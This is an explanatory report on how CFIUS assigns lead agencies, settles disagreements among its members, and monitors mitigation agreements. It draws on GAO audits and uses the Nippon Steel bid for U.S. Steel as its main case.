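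The Treasury's mixed duties are a better reason for it to chair the Committee. Several security departments already have votes, and they can force an investigation or hold up a clearance. If one of them also controlled the timetable and the regulations and spoke for the Committee in public, the case for approving a harmless deal would depend on Commerce, State and the Trade Representative. Heifetz and Grotto report that these three and the Treasury often used to argue for approval, and that lawyers and current and former officials think they do so less as security concerns have grown.

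Their complaint is therefore the opposite of the one GAO heard. They believe officials now ask companies too many questions and sometimes impose conditions to protect themselves from political criticism, especially when a buyer has any link to China. They would keep the Treasury in the chair and add an "Efficiency Advocate" to the Office of Investment Security to cut duplicate questions and publish figures on delays. Because the advocate would be subordinate to the Treasury's position in each case, it could expose wasted time but could not make the Treasury defend a deal it had decided not to defend.

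## How is a co-lead agency chosen, and what does it do?

The Treasury has expertise in corporate finance but not in technical subjects such as satellites or reactor fuel, so it shares the lead on a case with a department that has specialists in the relevant field. The legal term "lead agency" covers both the Treasury and its co-leads.

### The legal definition

Section 721, in the U.S. Code, requires the Treasury Secretary to designate, "as appropriate", one or more members of the Committee to lead on each deal and to negotiate any mitigation agreement. The Secretary makes another designation for monitoring after the deal closes. Under the White House order, a lead agency has "primary responsibility, on behalf of the Committee" for the specific activity the Treasury assigns it. The Defense Department therefore leads on a deal involving a weapons company only if the Treasury designates it,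 and only on the work the Treasury assigns it.

The regulations let the Treasury assign a co-lead all or part of an assessment (the Committee's work on a declaration), a review, an investigation, or the negotiation or monitoring of a mitigation agreement. For example, it could have Defense co-lead a whole review and bring in Energy only to negotiate one condition. The departments that co-led the review usually also handle the mitigation agreement, though Defense has sometimes signed agreements in cases it did not co-lead.

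The regulations did not always name the Treasury as a lead agency. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined a lead agency as "an agency designated by the Chairperson". The current definition, *31 C.F.R. § 800.230* (2020), begins with "the Department of the Treasury and any other agency designated by the Chairperson". It dates from the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the rule that put much of FIRRMA into effect. Practice did not change, because the Treasury was already co-leading every notice. But a Treasury Secretary who wanted to hand a case entirely to Defense would now have to amend the regulation first.

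### How the Treasury chooses

Congress set no test for choosing which department leads a review. The closest thing to one is a clause on mitigation agreements that refers to the designated department's expertise and knowledge of the issues. In practice, according to a February 2018 GAO study, the Committee identifies departments with relevant expertise at the start of each review.

The choice of co-lead also depends on a department's own reading of the notice. The Defense Department typically becomes a co-lead when it has identified a stake in the deal, for example because the American company is one of its suppliers. Many of these cases are easy to spot because notices describe what the company sells to the government.

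A department that joins the Committee for a single deal can co-lead it too.

### What a co-lead does during a case

A co-lead does more work on a case than the other members that review it. One Treasury official told GAO that the more often a department co-leads, the more time and staff it needs.

Committee members other than the Treasury and the co-leads can speak to the companies only through a lead agency or with one present. If the Treasury has not yet designated a lead agency, the chair fills that role. Restricting contact this way spares companies from dealing with nine departments separately and makes it harder for one department to strike a private deal.

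A department that wants to put conditions on a deal must first give the Committee a written statement of the risk and of the measures it considers reasonably necessary. Any member can write one. If the Committee approves the measures, the lead agency negotiates them with the companies, so a member that isn't leading can propose a condition but can't negotiate it alone.

The law also lets negotiators accept an agreement only if the Committee determines that it resolves the security concern, taking into account whether it is likely to work and whether the government can verify compliance. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agreement can't require a company to promise to obey laws that already bind it. If the companies withdraw their notice instead, the lead agency ensures that any interim protections and refiling dates are in place. Congress barred intelligence agencies from this task.

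Section 721 allows "the Committee or a lead agency" to enter into mitigation agreements on the Committee's behalf. Without a check, a co-lead could commit the whole Committee to terms the other members had never seen. The executive order therefore requires a lead agency to keep the Committee fully informed and to notify the chair of any material action it proposes. The notice must come early enough for the chair to consult the members and direct the agency to change the action or drop it.

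Formally, the chair is passing on the Committee's direction, but the chair's exclusive authority to act for the Committee still gives the chair more power than a co-lead. The order requires a co-lead to notify the chair of a material action, not to get approval, so a co-lead that hears nothing back can apparently go ahead. The order doesn't define "material action". Offering the companies a new condition would surely count, while asking for a parts list probably would not.

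When the Committee clears a deal, the lead agency drafts a certification to Congress for the chair's approval. The certification describes what the Committee did and states that all relevant national security factors "have received full consideration" and that no concerns remain unresolved. The law now lets the chair and the head of the lead agency delegate signing to Assistant Secretaries, even after an investigation. GAO reported in 2018 that more senior officials, a secretary or deputy secretary from each department, certified cases that had gone to investigation.

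The choice of co-lead also affects who in Congress hears about the deal. The certification goes to the party leaders in both chambers, to the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees, and to any committee that oversees the lead agency. If Defense co-leads, the armed services committees receive a copy.

### A worked example: radiation-hardened chips

Suppose a Dutch electronics group agrees to buy a small Colorado company that makes radiation-hardened chips, which keep working in radiation that would disrupt ordinary ones. The Defense Department uses the chips in satellites, and the Energy Department uses them in nuclear weapons work. The draft notice names both departments as customers. When the Treasury accepts the formal notice, it designates Defense and Energy as co-leads and sends the notice to every committee member.

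The Treasury drafts the analysis of whether the deal falls within the Committee's jurisdiction, and the Director of National Intelligence's office writes the threat analysis. Inside Defense, the industrial policy office sends the notice to the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and technical agencies, then combines their replies into one position. Energy's small staff asks specialists at the weapons laboratories how long it would take to approve another supplier. Commerce, which isn't leading, asks the companies on a call with the Treasury whether the buyer plans to move the chip designs to Europe.

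Near the end of the review, Defense concludes that the new owner could shut a production line that the government would need years to replace. It tells the chair that the threat is unresolved, and the Committee opens an investigation. Defense and Energy write a risk-based analysis that combines three findings:

- the threat, drawn from the director's analysis of the buyer;
- the vulnerability, which is the shortage of other suppliers;
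- the consequence, which is delay to satellites and weapons.

They also propose conditions requiring the company to keep production in the United States, limit access to its design files to approved staff, and give two years' warning before it stops making any chip the government buys.

The Committee approves these measures, and the three lead agencies open negotiations. The buyer offers one year's warning instead of two. Defense could accept that, but Energy's specialists could not approve a replacement chip so quickly. Because accepting the offer would be a material action, Defense notifies the chair. The chair consults the members and directs Defense to insist on two years' warning for the chips that Energy uses. The buyer agrees.

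The companies sign the mitigation agreement with the Treasury, Defense and Energy. Each of the other voting members then confirms to the Treasury, through a politically accountable official, that it has no unresolved concern. Defense and Energy have to agree which of them drafts the certification, because the executive order assigns the task to "the lead agency". Officials from all three lead agencies sign it, and the Treasury sends it to Congress.

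If the Treasury had named only Defense as a co-lead, Energy would still have reviewed the notice and could still have withheld its agreement. But Energy would have had no authority to negotiate the warning period, and no Energy official would have signed the certification. Being named a co-lead matters most to a department with a specific need that another co-lead might give up in negotiations.

### Who co-leads most often

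GAO's February 2018 study included a count of how often each department co-led in 2016, when the Committee reviewed 172 transactions.

| Department or office | Cases co-led in 2016 | Share of the 172 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 172 | 100% |
| Defense | 71 | 41% |
| Energy | 39 | 23% |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 19% |
| Commerce | 22 | 13% |
| Justice | 15 | 9% |
| State | 2 | 1% |
| U.S. Trade Representative | 0 | 0% |
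| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 0 | 0% |
| Agriculture (not a permanent member) | 3 | 2% |

The figures add up to far more than 172 because the Treasury leads every case and more than one department can co-lead the same case, as Defense and Energy did in the chip example. Departments other than the Treasury recorded 184 co-leads in the 172 cases.

Defense, Energy and Homeland Security accounted for 142 of those 184, or 77 percent. The nine voting members have equal votes, but their workloads vary widely. Energy co-led 39 cases with four dedicated staff, while the State Department co-led two. The distribution reflects which companies foreigners were buying in 2016 as well as how the Treasury chose co-leads, so it would shift if buyers turned from aerospace suppliers to, say, companies that hold health data. The counts also give routine and contentious cases equal weight.

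The cases Defense co-led were harder than average. In 2015 and 2016, the Committee reviewed 315 transactions and investigated 145 of them, or 46 percent. Defense co-led 136 of the reviews, and 83 of those, or 61 percent, went to investigation, according to GAO's July 2018 audit of Defense. The other 179 transactions therefore led to 62 investigations, or 35 percent. Defense also co-led seven deals that companies abandoned over security concerns in those two years, and GAO counted eight for the whole Committee in its February study. Some of this gap exists because Defense tends to co-lead when it already sees a problem.

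The government does not appear to have published a newer breakdown for all the departments. The July 2018 audit has a later figure for Defense alone, which co-led 99 cases in 2017. That was about 42 percent of the 238 reviews the Committee began that year, almost the same share as in 2016. Some of the 2017 cases were still open when GAO collected the data, so the final count may differ a little.

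### Defense's difficulties as a co-lead

GAO did the audit for a House Armed Services subcommittee. It analysed Defense's cases from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine of the more than 30 Defense organizations that review notices. It did not choose those nine to represent the rest. The public version of its report leaves out details that Defense and the Treasury considered sensitive.

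Defense co-led 57 percent more cases in 2017 than in 2012. The office that coordinated them, then called Manufacturing and Industrial Base Policy, grew from 12 authorized positions to 17. Most of the specialist knowledge was in nine other organizations, which usually had no money for the Committee's work. Only four of them had staff dedicated to it, and at one, a single person spent a few hours a month on it.

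Some of the problems had more to do with instructions than staffing. Defense had no agreed list of emerging technologies to protect. Officials at four organizations said it could be hard to explain the risk of selling a company whose technology no defense program yet used. The Treasury relies on Defense to recognize a military interest, so this weakness could affect both who leads a case and how well Defense leads it.

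The three military departments also used different tests for deals near their bases. Two examined every deal individually. The third examined only deals that involved buyers from certain countries and sites within a set distance of certain locations. In one case, that department reported no national security risk from a deal near a training range that all three used, because the deal did not meet its criteria. The Committee found enough risk that it planned to recommend that the President block or suspend the deal, and the companies withdrew. The other departments' reviews compensated for the third's narrower test, but a co-lead that depends on such overlap may miss a risk that only one of its offices can detect.

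Defense's written policy dated from 2010 and still reflected a time when a different office ran the work. Officials had spent more than three years revising it, and blamed the delay on staff departures and leadership changes. The policy called for reviewing organizations to propose mitigation measures as part of their risk analysis. Several said they did not, or that the coordinating office had asked them not to.

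A foreign buyer willing to accept conditions could also lose a deal because the co-lead lacked the staff to monitor them. By the end of 2017, Defense was monitoring 84 of the Committee's 141 mitigation agreements. Officials at three organizations doubted that it could oversee them properly and said that it should recommend blocking deals more often instead. The coordinating office warned that it might have to do so if staff shortages continued.

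### What has changed since

GAO made eight recommendations, seven of them to Defense or its officials, and lists seven of the eight as carried out. Defense's budget for the Committee's work rose from an average of $2.4 million a year to $24.5 million for fiscal year 2023. By March 2022, the coordinating office, now called Industrial Policy, had 60 positions, with only eight held by federal employees and the other 52 by contractors. Contractors can research companies and draft analyses, but the department still needs officials to settle its position and defend it before the Committee.

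In December 2021 the Defense Department replaced its 2010 policy. The new policy gives the department's research and engineering office responsibility for assessing whether a company is critical to developing an emerging technology. It requires reviewers to consider how close a deal is to critical infrastructure, and makes the industrial policy office primarily responsible for mitigation plans, with help from organizations that have relevant expertise. Representatives of those organizations now meet quarterly. The Treasury acted on the one recommendation addressed to it by stating that a notice is incomplete unless it includes addresses or coordinates for every American site.

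On paper, these changes address most of GAO's criticisms. GAO closed its recommendations after examining budgets, staffing charts and the new policy, and hearing from officials. That is good evidence that Defense has more people and clearer instructions, but not that the military departments now spot the same risks.

The GAO recommendation still open in August 2025 was for Defense to assess whether it needed more legal authority to deal with foreign investment in emerging technology. Defense replied in 2019 that FIRRMA should be enough. In 2022 it said it would make the assessment once Commerce had finished the related rules, but by August 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

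## What happens when the agencies disagree?

The Committee decides by consensus, so five of its nine voting members can't clear a deal if the other four object. A case normally ends when the members agree that the deal may go ahead, with conditions if necessary, or when the companies withdraw, as GAO found in 2018. Otherwise the Committee can send the case to the President.

The term "voting member" is a little misleading, because Section 721, in the U.S. Code, sets no number of votes that would decide a case. A vote gives a member the power to withhold agreement. The Treasury and the lead agency can't honestly certify to Congress that no security concern remains unresolved while a member still has one. A single member can thus stop the Committee from clearing a deal, but only the President can prohibit it.

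### How an objection reaches the President

Any member except the two nonvoting ones can force an investigation at the end of the review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation* (2020), the member has to believe that the deal poses a threat that hasn't been mitigated, but doesn't have to prove it. As a nonvoting member, the Director of National Intelligence can report a serious threat but can't force an investigation over it. Members who join for a single deal can force one, so Agriculture could do so over the sale of a seed company.

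After that, section 1718 of FIRRMA requires any member that finds an unresolved concern to recommend suspending the deal, referring it to the President or attaching conditions, and to help supply the risk analysis behind that recommendation.

Suppose a foreign company is buying a maker of software for water plants, and Homeland Security objects. Homeland Security has to describe what the buyer might want to do and is able to do, which weakness in the software would let the buyer do it, and what would happen to the towns that depend on the plants. General distrust of the buyer isn't enough. Commerce may agree about the buyer and the towns but reply that operators can switch off the software's remote access. The departments then disagree about a technical question, which engineers can answer.

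If the members still can't agree on a recommendation, those who support an alternative must justify it in writing and, as appropriate, supply their own risk analysis. This duty can fall on lenient members as well as strict ones. For example, if Homeland Security wants the President to block the sale and Commerce thinks conditions would be enough, Commerce must explain why in writing. Congress did not specify who receives the statement, and section 1718 doesn't require the Committee to show it to the companies.

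Disputes move up through the departments. Treasury officials told GAO that when members disagreed about whether the Committee had jurisdiction, senior officials at each agency took up the case until they reached consensus. Members also discuss disputed conditions until they agree. Neither Section 721 nor the executive order sets out which ranks should try to settle a dispute, or in what order. As a result, much depends on how hard the departments push and how many days remain.

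Under the White House order, the Committee must send the President a report if it recommends a prohibition, can't decide whether to recommend one, or wants the President to decide. The deadline favors members who object to a deal, because those who want to clear it have to win over every colleague before the investigation ends.

### Why departments can't bargain separately

When every member must agree, each can ask for something in return for its consent. Energy could offer to drop its objection in return for a research partnership with one of its laboratories, and Commerce could then make a demand of its own. An agency must give the Committee a written statement before it proposes a condition, and this requirement removes most of the opportunity for such trades. The agency has to tie each condition to a security risk, taking the intelligence director's analysis into account, and the lead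 agency can negotiate only measures that the Committee has approved. A research partnership that did nothing to reduce a security risk would need the approval of eight other members who gained nothing from it.

The rule has a drawback for companies. If members disagree about whether any conditions could work, the Committee approves none, so the lead agencies have nothing to negotiate, and the companies can keep sending proposals without getting a reply. This may explain part of what happened to Nippon Steel, though the companies in that deal blamed political orders.

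### Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.1 billion. U.S. Steel had turned down Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival whose bid the United Steelworkers union supported. The fullest public account of the case is the *Petition for Review* (2025) that U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel filed when they later sued. It gives their side, though it quotes the Committee's letters.

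The companies filed their notice on March 11, 2024. Three days later, before the Committee had accepted the notice, President Biden said it was "vital" that U.S. Steel remain "domestically owned and operated". The union endorsed him for reelection on March 20, and the Committee opened the case on March 26. It moved to an investigation in May, and the companies then withdrew and refiled.

On August 31, more than five months after the case opened, the Committee first told Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel its concerns, in a 17-page letter, and gave them one business day to respond. It was mainly concerned that Nippon Steel might make decisions that reduced American steel production. It also thought Nippon Steel might interfere with U.S. Steel's practice of bringing trade cases against imports.

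The companies answered with 100 pages and then submitted four versions of a national security agreement. They offered a board with a majority of American citizens and a committee, independent of Nippon Steel, to oversee decisions on trade cases. Under the final version, they would have needed the Committee's approval for ten years to cut capacity at any U.S. Steel plant but one. By the companies' account, the staff said that they were in "listen mode" and that their political superiors had not authorized them to comment on the drafts. On December 20 the deputy secretaries of the member departments held a call with the companies and asked no questions.

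The Committee referred the deal to the President on December 23, the deadline for the companies' third filing and nearly nine months after it accepted the first notice. It told the companies that it had been unable to reach consensus. President Biden prohibited the deal on January 3, 2025, calling a strong, domestically owned steel industry "an essential national security priority" (Thompson Hine, *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel*, 2025).

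### Who objected, and to what

As the companies describe the Committee's letter of December 23, the members couldn't agree on whether the companies' proposed measures were enough. The U.S. Agency for Global Media relayed a newspaper report to the same effect. The Committee did identify a risk in the letter, that lower output at U.S. Steel could cause shortages in industries critical to national security, though it acknowledged that the government doesn't directly buy the kind of steel U.S. Steel makes. Thompson Hine, a law firm, wrote that the members couldn't agree on whether the deal posed a security risk at all, but the letter is better evidence.

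The Committee didn't publish its members' positions, so outsiders have had to rely on press reports, some based on anonymous sources. *Final Thoughts* (Bernard, 2024) summarized a December 2024 *Financial Times* article, and the law firm Linklaters also drew on later reports.

| Member | Reported position |
|---|---|
| U.S. Trade Representative | Led the opposition |
| Energy | "Reservations" at first, then opposition |
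| Commerce (a co-lead, according to the companies) | "Reservations", according to one anonymous source |
| Defense, State, Treasury | Saw no national security risk |
| Justice | Did not share the opponents' objections |

The companies believed that about two-thirds of the members found the companies' measures sufficient. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department office that handles the Committee's cases, also inferred from press reports that a majority favored clearing the deal, according to S&P Global. The table shows only four of the nine members clearly on that side, one short of a majority, so the inference is plausible but unproven.

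The law firm Freshfields argued that the split was unprecedented because earlier efforts to block deals had come from agencies with security expertise. This time the Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, reportedly led the effort without support from the Defense Department. Her office is well placed to judge whether a foreign owner would let U.S. Steel keep bringing trade cases, but it is less clear whether the answer matters to national security. In a December 14 letter obtained by Reuters, the Committee argued that, in a weaker market, Nippon Steel might redirect the money it had promised for U.S. Steel's aging plants. Lawyers who specialize in the Committee's cases told Reuters that such investment issues had no tie to national security and that a robust agreement could resolve them.

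### What the lawsuit showed

The companies sued on January 6, 2025, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can hear challenges to actions under Section 721. Because courts can't review the President's decision, much of the case concerned the process that led to it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court had held that a buyer must be able to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel argued that, although they had received the letters, they had no real chance to change anyone's mind because the President had already decided. In their opening brief a month later, they called the review a "sham" (The Japan Times, 2025).

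The companies also argued that the Committee had broken the law by referring the deal without every member's view of the risk. But Section 721 requires a member to make a recommendation if it has an unresolved concern, and to write a justification if it supports an alternative. A member with no strong opinion need not write anything. The companies conceded that they didn't know what the members had sent the President.

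The companies' complaint about access is harder to dismiss. They wrote that the Committee gave them no chance to engage with Tai, the member they most needed to persuade. Because the Committee decides by consensus, she could withhold clearance, but no rule required her to hear the companies' answer in person.

The companies' suit might have had limited prospects because the law gives the President so much authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nippon, US Steel Sue to Save Merger After Biden Blocks It*. The companies got a new review without a court ruling. President Trump had also vowed to block the deal before he took office (Fortune, 2025), but on April 7 he ordered the Committee to review it again. According to the law firm Cravath, he directed it to consider whether the companies' proposed measures were sufficient, the question that had divided its members in December.

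The Committee sent President Trump its recommendation on May 21, and on June 13 he allowed Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel to go ahead if the companies signed a national security agreement, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Cravath points out that he kept President Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might take action that threatened national security. He disagreed only about whether an agreement could deal with the threat. The recommendation is confidential, and a new administration had replaced the department heads, so it's hard to tell from the outcome whether anyone who objected in 2024 was persuaded.

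The agreement went further than the companies' own drafts. It gave the government a perpetual "golden share", which carries special rights over a company's decisions. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* describes it as apparently the first the Committee has required. The case was also the first in which a President reopened a review that an earlier President had closed.

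### Is consensus a good rule?

The best argument for consensus is that it protects the member who knows most. If a foreign company wanted to buy a supplier of reactor fuel, Energy would have one vote in nine under majority rule, and members who know less about reactors could outvote it. Under consensus, they have to persuade Energy or find conditions that satisfy it. Consensus also helps companies whose deals are approved, because no department has been overruled and left with a reason to obstruct the buyer by other means.

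The U.S. Code allows an interagency committee that settles disputes over export licenses to decide some cases by majority vote, including those on commercial communications satellites and on emerging or foundational technology. If press reports are right, a majority vote in CFIUS might well have cleared Nippon Steel's purchase in 2024. But the same rule would let five members approve the sale of a missile supplier over Defense's objection. Such a mistake would be harder to repair than a wrongly blocked steel merger, which a later President was able to revive.

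Seeking consensus also takes time, though nobody can measure how much. The Committee publishes how many cases go to investigation and how many notices companies withdraw, but not how often its members disagreed. Even in the Nippon Steel case, which took nine months, it is hard to tell how much of that time went to seeking consensus, because the companies asked for both refilings and a presidential election fell in the middle.

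Congress learns less about a deadlock than about a clearance, because Section 721 requires no certified report on a case that goes to the President. FIRRMA requires the Committee to notify Congress, in its classified annual report, when it recommends a prohibition. A deadlocked Committee may make no recommendation, so this requirement may not apply, and the members of Congress entitled to a briefing on the case would have to ask for one.

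The most serious objection to consensus is that it sends the hardest cases to a politician. A decision that affects an important ally and thousands of jobs arguably belongs with someone voters can remove, and the President has to announce it publicly. But a President who already wants to block a deal needs only one member to hold out. A dissenting member must supply a risk analysis, which is a weak safeguard because Section 721 names nobody to judge whether the analysis is sound.

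Eichelberger and Brown (2025) argue in *US Steel-Nippon Steel 'de novo' CFIUS review marks further politicization of process* that Presidents Biden and Trump both misused the Committee, Biden to win votes and Trump to extract more investment from Nippon Steel. Jonathan Gafni, a former CFIUS official, told Global Competition Review that the case should raise concerns about political interference in a "historically technocratic process". The law firm Jenner & Block was less worried. It attributed Biden's decision to an unusual combination of election-year politics and procedural irregularities, and thought the decision unlikely to change how the Committee treats most Japanese investors.

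Majority voting would not have kept politics out, because the President appoints the department heads and can dismiss them. A President determined to stop the purchase could have pressed five of them instead of relying on one, though that would have been harder, especially with Defense, State and the Treasury reportedly on the other side.

Congress could make deadlocks easier to scrutinize without giving up consensus. It could require the Committee to send the members' written alternatives, classified where necessary, to the congressional leaders who already receive its certifications. A member who forced a case up to the President would then know that someone outside the executive branch would read the reasons.

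## Who checks that companies keep to their agreements?

Disagreements among members about a deal are often about whether conditions would work. That depends partly on whether anyone will check that the company complies with them after the deal closes. The Committee has no inspectors of its own, so its member agencies do the checking. Agreements generally have no end date, so the work grows with each new one.

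### Who monitors an agreement

Once the companies sign a mitigation agreement, the Treasury designates the agencies that will monitor it. Officials call one the lead monitoring agency and any other a co-lead, according to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit of how the Committee enforces its agreements. All of them must check compliance, but the lead is generally the company's main contact and coordinates the work.

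The department with the expertise generally takes the lead at this stage, and the Treasury becomes a co-lead. For the Colorado company that makes radiation-hardened chips, the Treasury might name Defense as the lead monitoring agency, with Energy and itself as co-leads. The company would then call Defense when it wanted to stop making a chip.

The Treasury used to play only a minor part in monitoring. Its officials told GAO that it often lacked the expertise or resources to do more. Since April 2019 it has co-led every new agreement so that, as chair, it can oversee and coordinate the work more effectively. The Treasury can now compare how all the departments treat the companies they monitor, which is useful if two of them respond differently to the same kind of breach. This change applies only to new agreements, so the Treasury may still have little to do with some older ones.

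At the end of 2022, Defense monitored the most agreements, followed by the Treasury. Almost half of Defense's agreements dealt with the risk that a new owner would stop supplying the government. Energy, Homeland Security and Justice also monitor a large number.

FIRRMA requires a compliance plan for each agreement. The plan names the agency with primary responsibility and sets out how and how often that agency will check compliance, whether an outsider will help, and what will happen if the company doesn't cooperate. GAO found that the five agencies understood this duty differently. Energy wrote a detailed plan for each agreement, while the Treasury and Defense kept trackers with summary details. Homeland Security officials thought their existing guidance and the agreements themselves were enough. Justice officials believed the Treasury kept the plans for everyone. CFIUS has since reported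 that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan, but it gave no figure for older ones.

### How the agencies keep watch

GAO read 19 agreements to see which monitoring tools they included.

| Provision | Agreements, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| The company must hire people who meet set criteria, such as a security officer | 17 |
| The government may inspect sites, records and systems, and interview staff | 16 |
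| The company must adopt specific policies or procedures | 11 |
| The company must hire an outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

GAO cautioned that these figures cannot be generalized. It chose the agreements to illustrate how monitoring works, and they made up less than a tenth of all active agreements.

A security officer works at the company and makes sure it carries out the agreement day to day. The company nominates a candidate, and the monitoring agencies interview and approve that person. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a resident U.S. citizen who had no other nationality and was eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Some agreements also require a security director, who sits on the board and checks that its strategic decisions are consistent with the agreement.

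These people are in an awkward position because they work for the company but also report on it. CFIUS expects them to act as they reasonably believe the national security interest requires, and to meet the agencies without anyone else from the company present. They must not advise the company on matters that could conflict with their duties. The arrangement also depends on the owners leaving them in place. In one case the majority shareholders had all of a company's independent directors removed, which left the security director's seat vacant and the board's security committee defunct.

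The agencies can also approve or reject the policies that an agreement requires. One agreement required a policy on what the American business could tell its foreign buyer. Defense officials said that agreements often give the agencies a set period to review proposed policies, and that an agency that misses the deadline may lose the chance to object. A weak policy can therefore take effect without approval because an overworked officer didn't review it in time.

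Site visits let the agencies check whether a company follows its policies. They examine records and systems and interview managers and other employees, sometimes by video. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. After one visit they told a company to update a policy and its staff training. The agencies coordinate with the company and set an agenda beforehand, so visits are better at finding careless mistakes than breaches someone wants to hide.

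Outside auditors check whether a company complied during a set period, while outside monitors work with it continuously and report to the agencies. The company hires and pays both, which saves the government money but creates a conflict of interest. Section 721 therefore requires the Committee to ensure that an outside monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the companies, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. The agencies can also reject a nominee, so a monitor who wants more of this work has reason to satisfy them as well as the company.

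Treasury officials told GAO they planned to hire more staff, partly to rely less on outside monitors. Defense officials thought the whole Committee should make that decision. If outside monitors did less, each department's own officers would have to do more.

### More agreements than the monitors can handle

The Committee had about five active agreements at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022, roughly four times as many as in 2012. Treasury officials attributed the growth since 2015 to an increase in notices, which they said was partly due to FIRRMA widening the Committee's jurisdiction. The total was 234 at the end of 2025, down from 242 a year earlier, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

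The total is only a rough measure of the work. Monitoring a promise to keep supplying the government may require little more than checking that the company still makes the product, even when the product is vital. Agreements that protect data take more work because they also include technical restrictions, and they have become more common. Any agreement takes the most work at the start, when the company is nominating people and writing policies.

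Even so, the agencies were well short of their own goals during GAO's audit, which ended in January 2024. Defense wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27, so it would have needed about 80 percent more officers to meet the goal. Defense also lacked the staff to make its target of one or two visits a year for each case. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements Treasury was making one about every three years.

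Energy sometimes lacked the staff to lead on agreements in its own field, so it left the lead to an agency with comparable interests and more resources. That agency could still consult Energy's scientists, but its officers might not recognize a technical problem in a company's report and so might never ask. Officials at three of the five agencies said that staffing didn't decide whether they signed on to an agreement, because they preferred to deal with risks in their own fields regardless. This preference keeps the expertise where it is needed, but it also helps explain the caseloads.

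The agencies made more than 40 site visits in 2023, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2024), then 79 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. That was about one visit for every three agreements in 2024 and one for every six in 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) described the fall as the Trump administration scaling back an expansion under President Biden. But it also calculated that the five-year average was 39 without 2024, so 2024 was the unusual year. Lapses in federal funding may also have contributed to the fall, since CFIUS reported considerable staffing shortages in 2025.

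The usual number of visits may have been too low, so a return to it isn't necessarily reassuring. The four years in MLex's lower average include the period when Defense and Treasury officials told GAO they were falling short.

### What happens after a breach

Most violations come to light because companies report them, according to Colin Costello, a Freshfields lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies on the Committee. Treasury officials told GAO that most were minor, such as a missed reporting deadline, and that they usually happened while a company was still putting its new policies in place. The officials also had trouble counting violations, partly because the agencies kept records differently. The Committee now has a shared case management system, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. A low count would still be weak evidence of good compliance,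 because it could miss breaches that companies hide.

The monitoring agencies can deal with many breaches themselves. They can agree with the company on a remediation plan, which might require more training or tighter internal controls. They can also send a letter that records the violation without a fine but may count against the company if it breaks the rules again. The Treasury says such letters have generally gone to first-time offenders whose inadvertent breaches did no harm to national security. One went to a company that had failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

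In more serious cases, the Committee can seek a court order or require a company to file its future deals for up to five years. It can also impose a fine, but only if every member agrees. The Treasury lists nine penalties.

| Year | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data |
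| 2023 | $100,000 and $200,000 | In two separate cases, failure to sell a foreign stake by the deadline |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Failure, twice, to keep a notice of foreign ownership on a website |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five material misstatements in a filing, with forged documents and signatures |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removal of the independent directors, which left no security director |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
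| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile's failure to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly |

Up to 2022 the Committee had imposed only two penalties, but its fines for 2024 total almost $88 million, though it may waive part of one $18 million fine. The true number of penalties may be higher, since Treasury officials have said they may delay publication to protect confidentiality. The National Law Review reported five for 2024, one more than the Treasury lists. Pillsbury likewise warned against concluding that there were no penalties in 2025 because the annual report disclosed none. Late in 2024 the Treasury raised the maximum fine, which for breaching an agreement had been the greater of $250,000 and the value of the deal.

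The T-Mobile case was slow. The company's violations took place between August 2020 and June 2021, the Committee sent the first penalty notice in 2023, and the case ended in 2024. The investigation may have taken much of that time, but officials at the monitoring agencies told GAO that the need for consensus also delayed some enforcement actions.

Because the Committee decides by consensus, one doubtful member can keep a risky buyer out, but can also block a fine against a company that broke its agreement, even if the department that wants the fine knows the case best. Consensus does protect companies from a monitor with a grudge, but companies can also petition the Committee to reconsider a penalty.

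### The missing procedures

GAO's main criticism was that the Committee had no agreed written process for deciding on enforcement. The Treasury had internal guidance, and in 2022 it published guidelines on the factors that make a penalty more or less likely, such as harm to security and whether the company reported the breach itself. But no document for the whole Committee explained how members should settle disagreements, how long each step should take or which officials had to agree. Treasury officials argued that they couldn't set criteria for when to act because every case is different, but GAO was asking for a procedure, which the Committee could follow in every case and still reach different results. The Treasury agreed that the process needed clarifying.

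Ending old agreements had a similar problem. Section 721 requires the Treasury and the lead monitoring agency to review each agreement periodically, and to end or change it when the threat no longer justifies it. For example, Defense may consider ending a supply agreement once its program no longer uses the product. But officials told GAO that they didn't know what evidence would justify ending an agreement or how to resolve a dispute about it. Requests to end one typically took many months. An officer with 27 agreements might reasonably leave an unneeded one in place to avoid the work of ending it, which would keep the caseload high.

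GAO lists three of its five recommendations as implemented. Two of the three concerned staffing, and the other concerned old agreements. In February 2025 the Treasury reported that the Committee had agreed on written procedures for changing and ending them. The members also promised to consider every two years whether to end each agreement.

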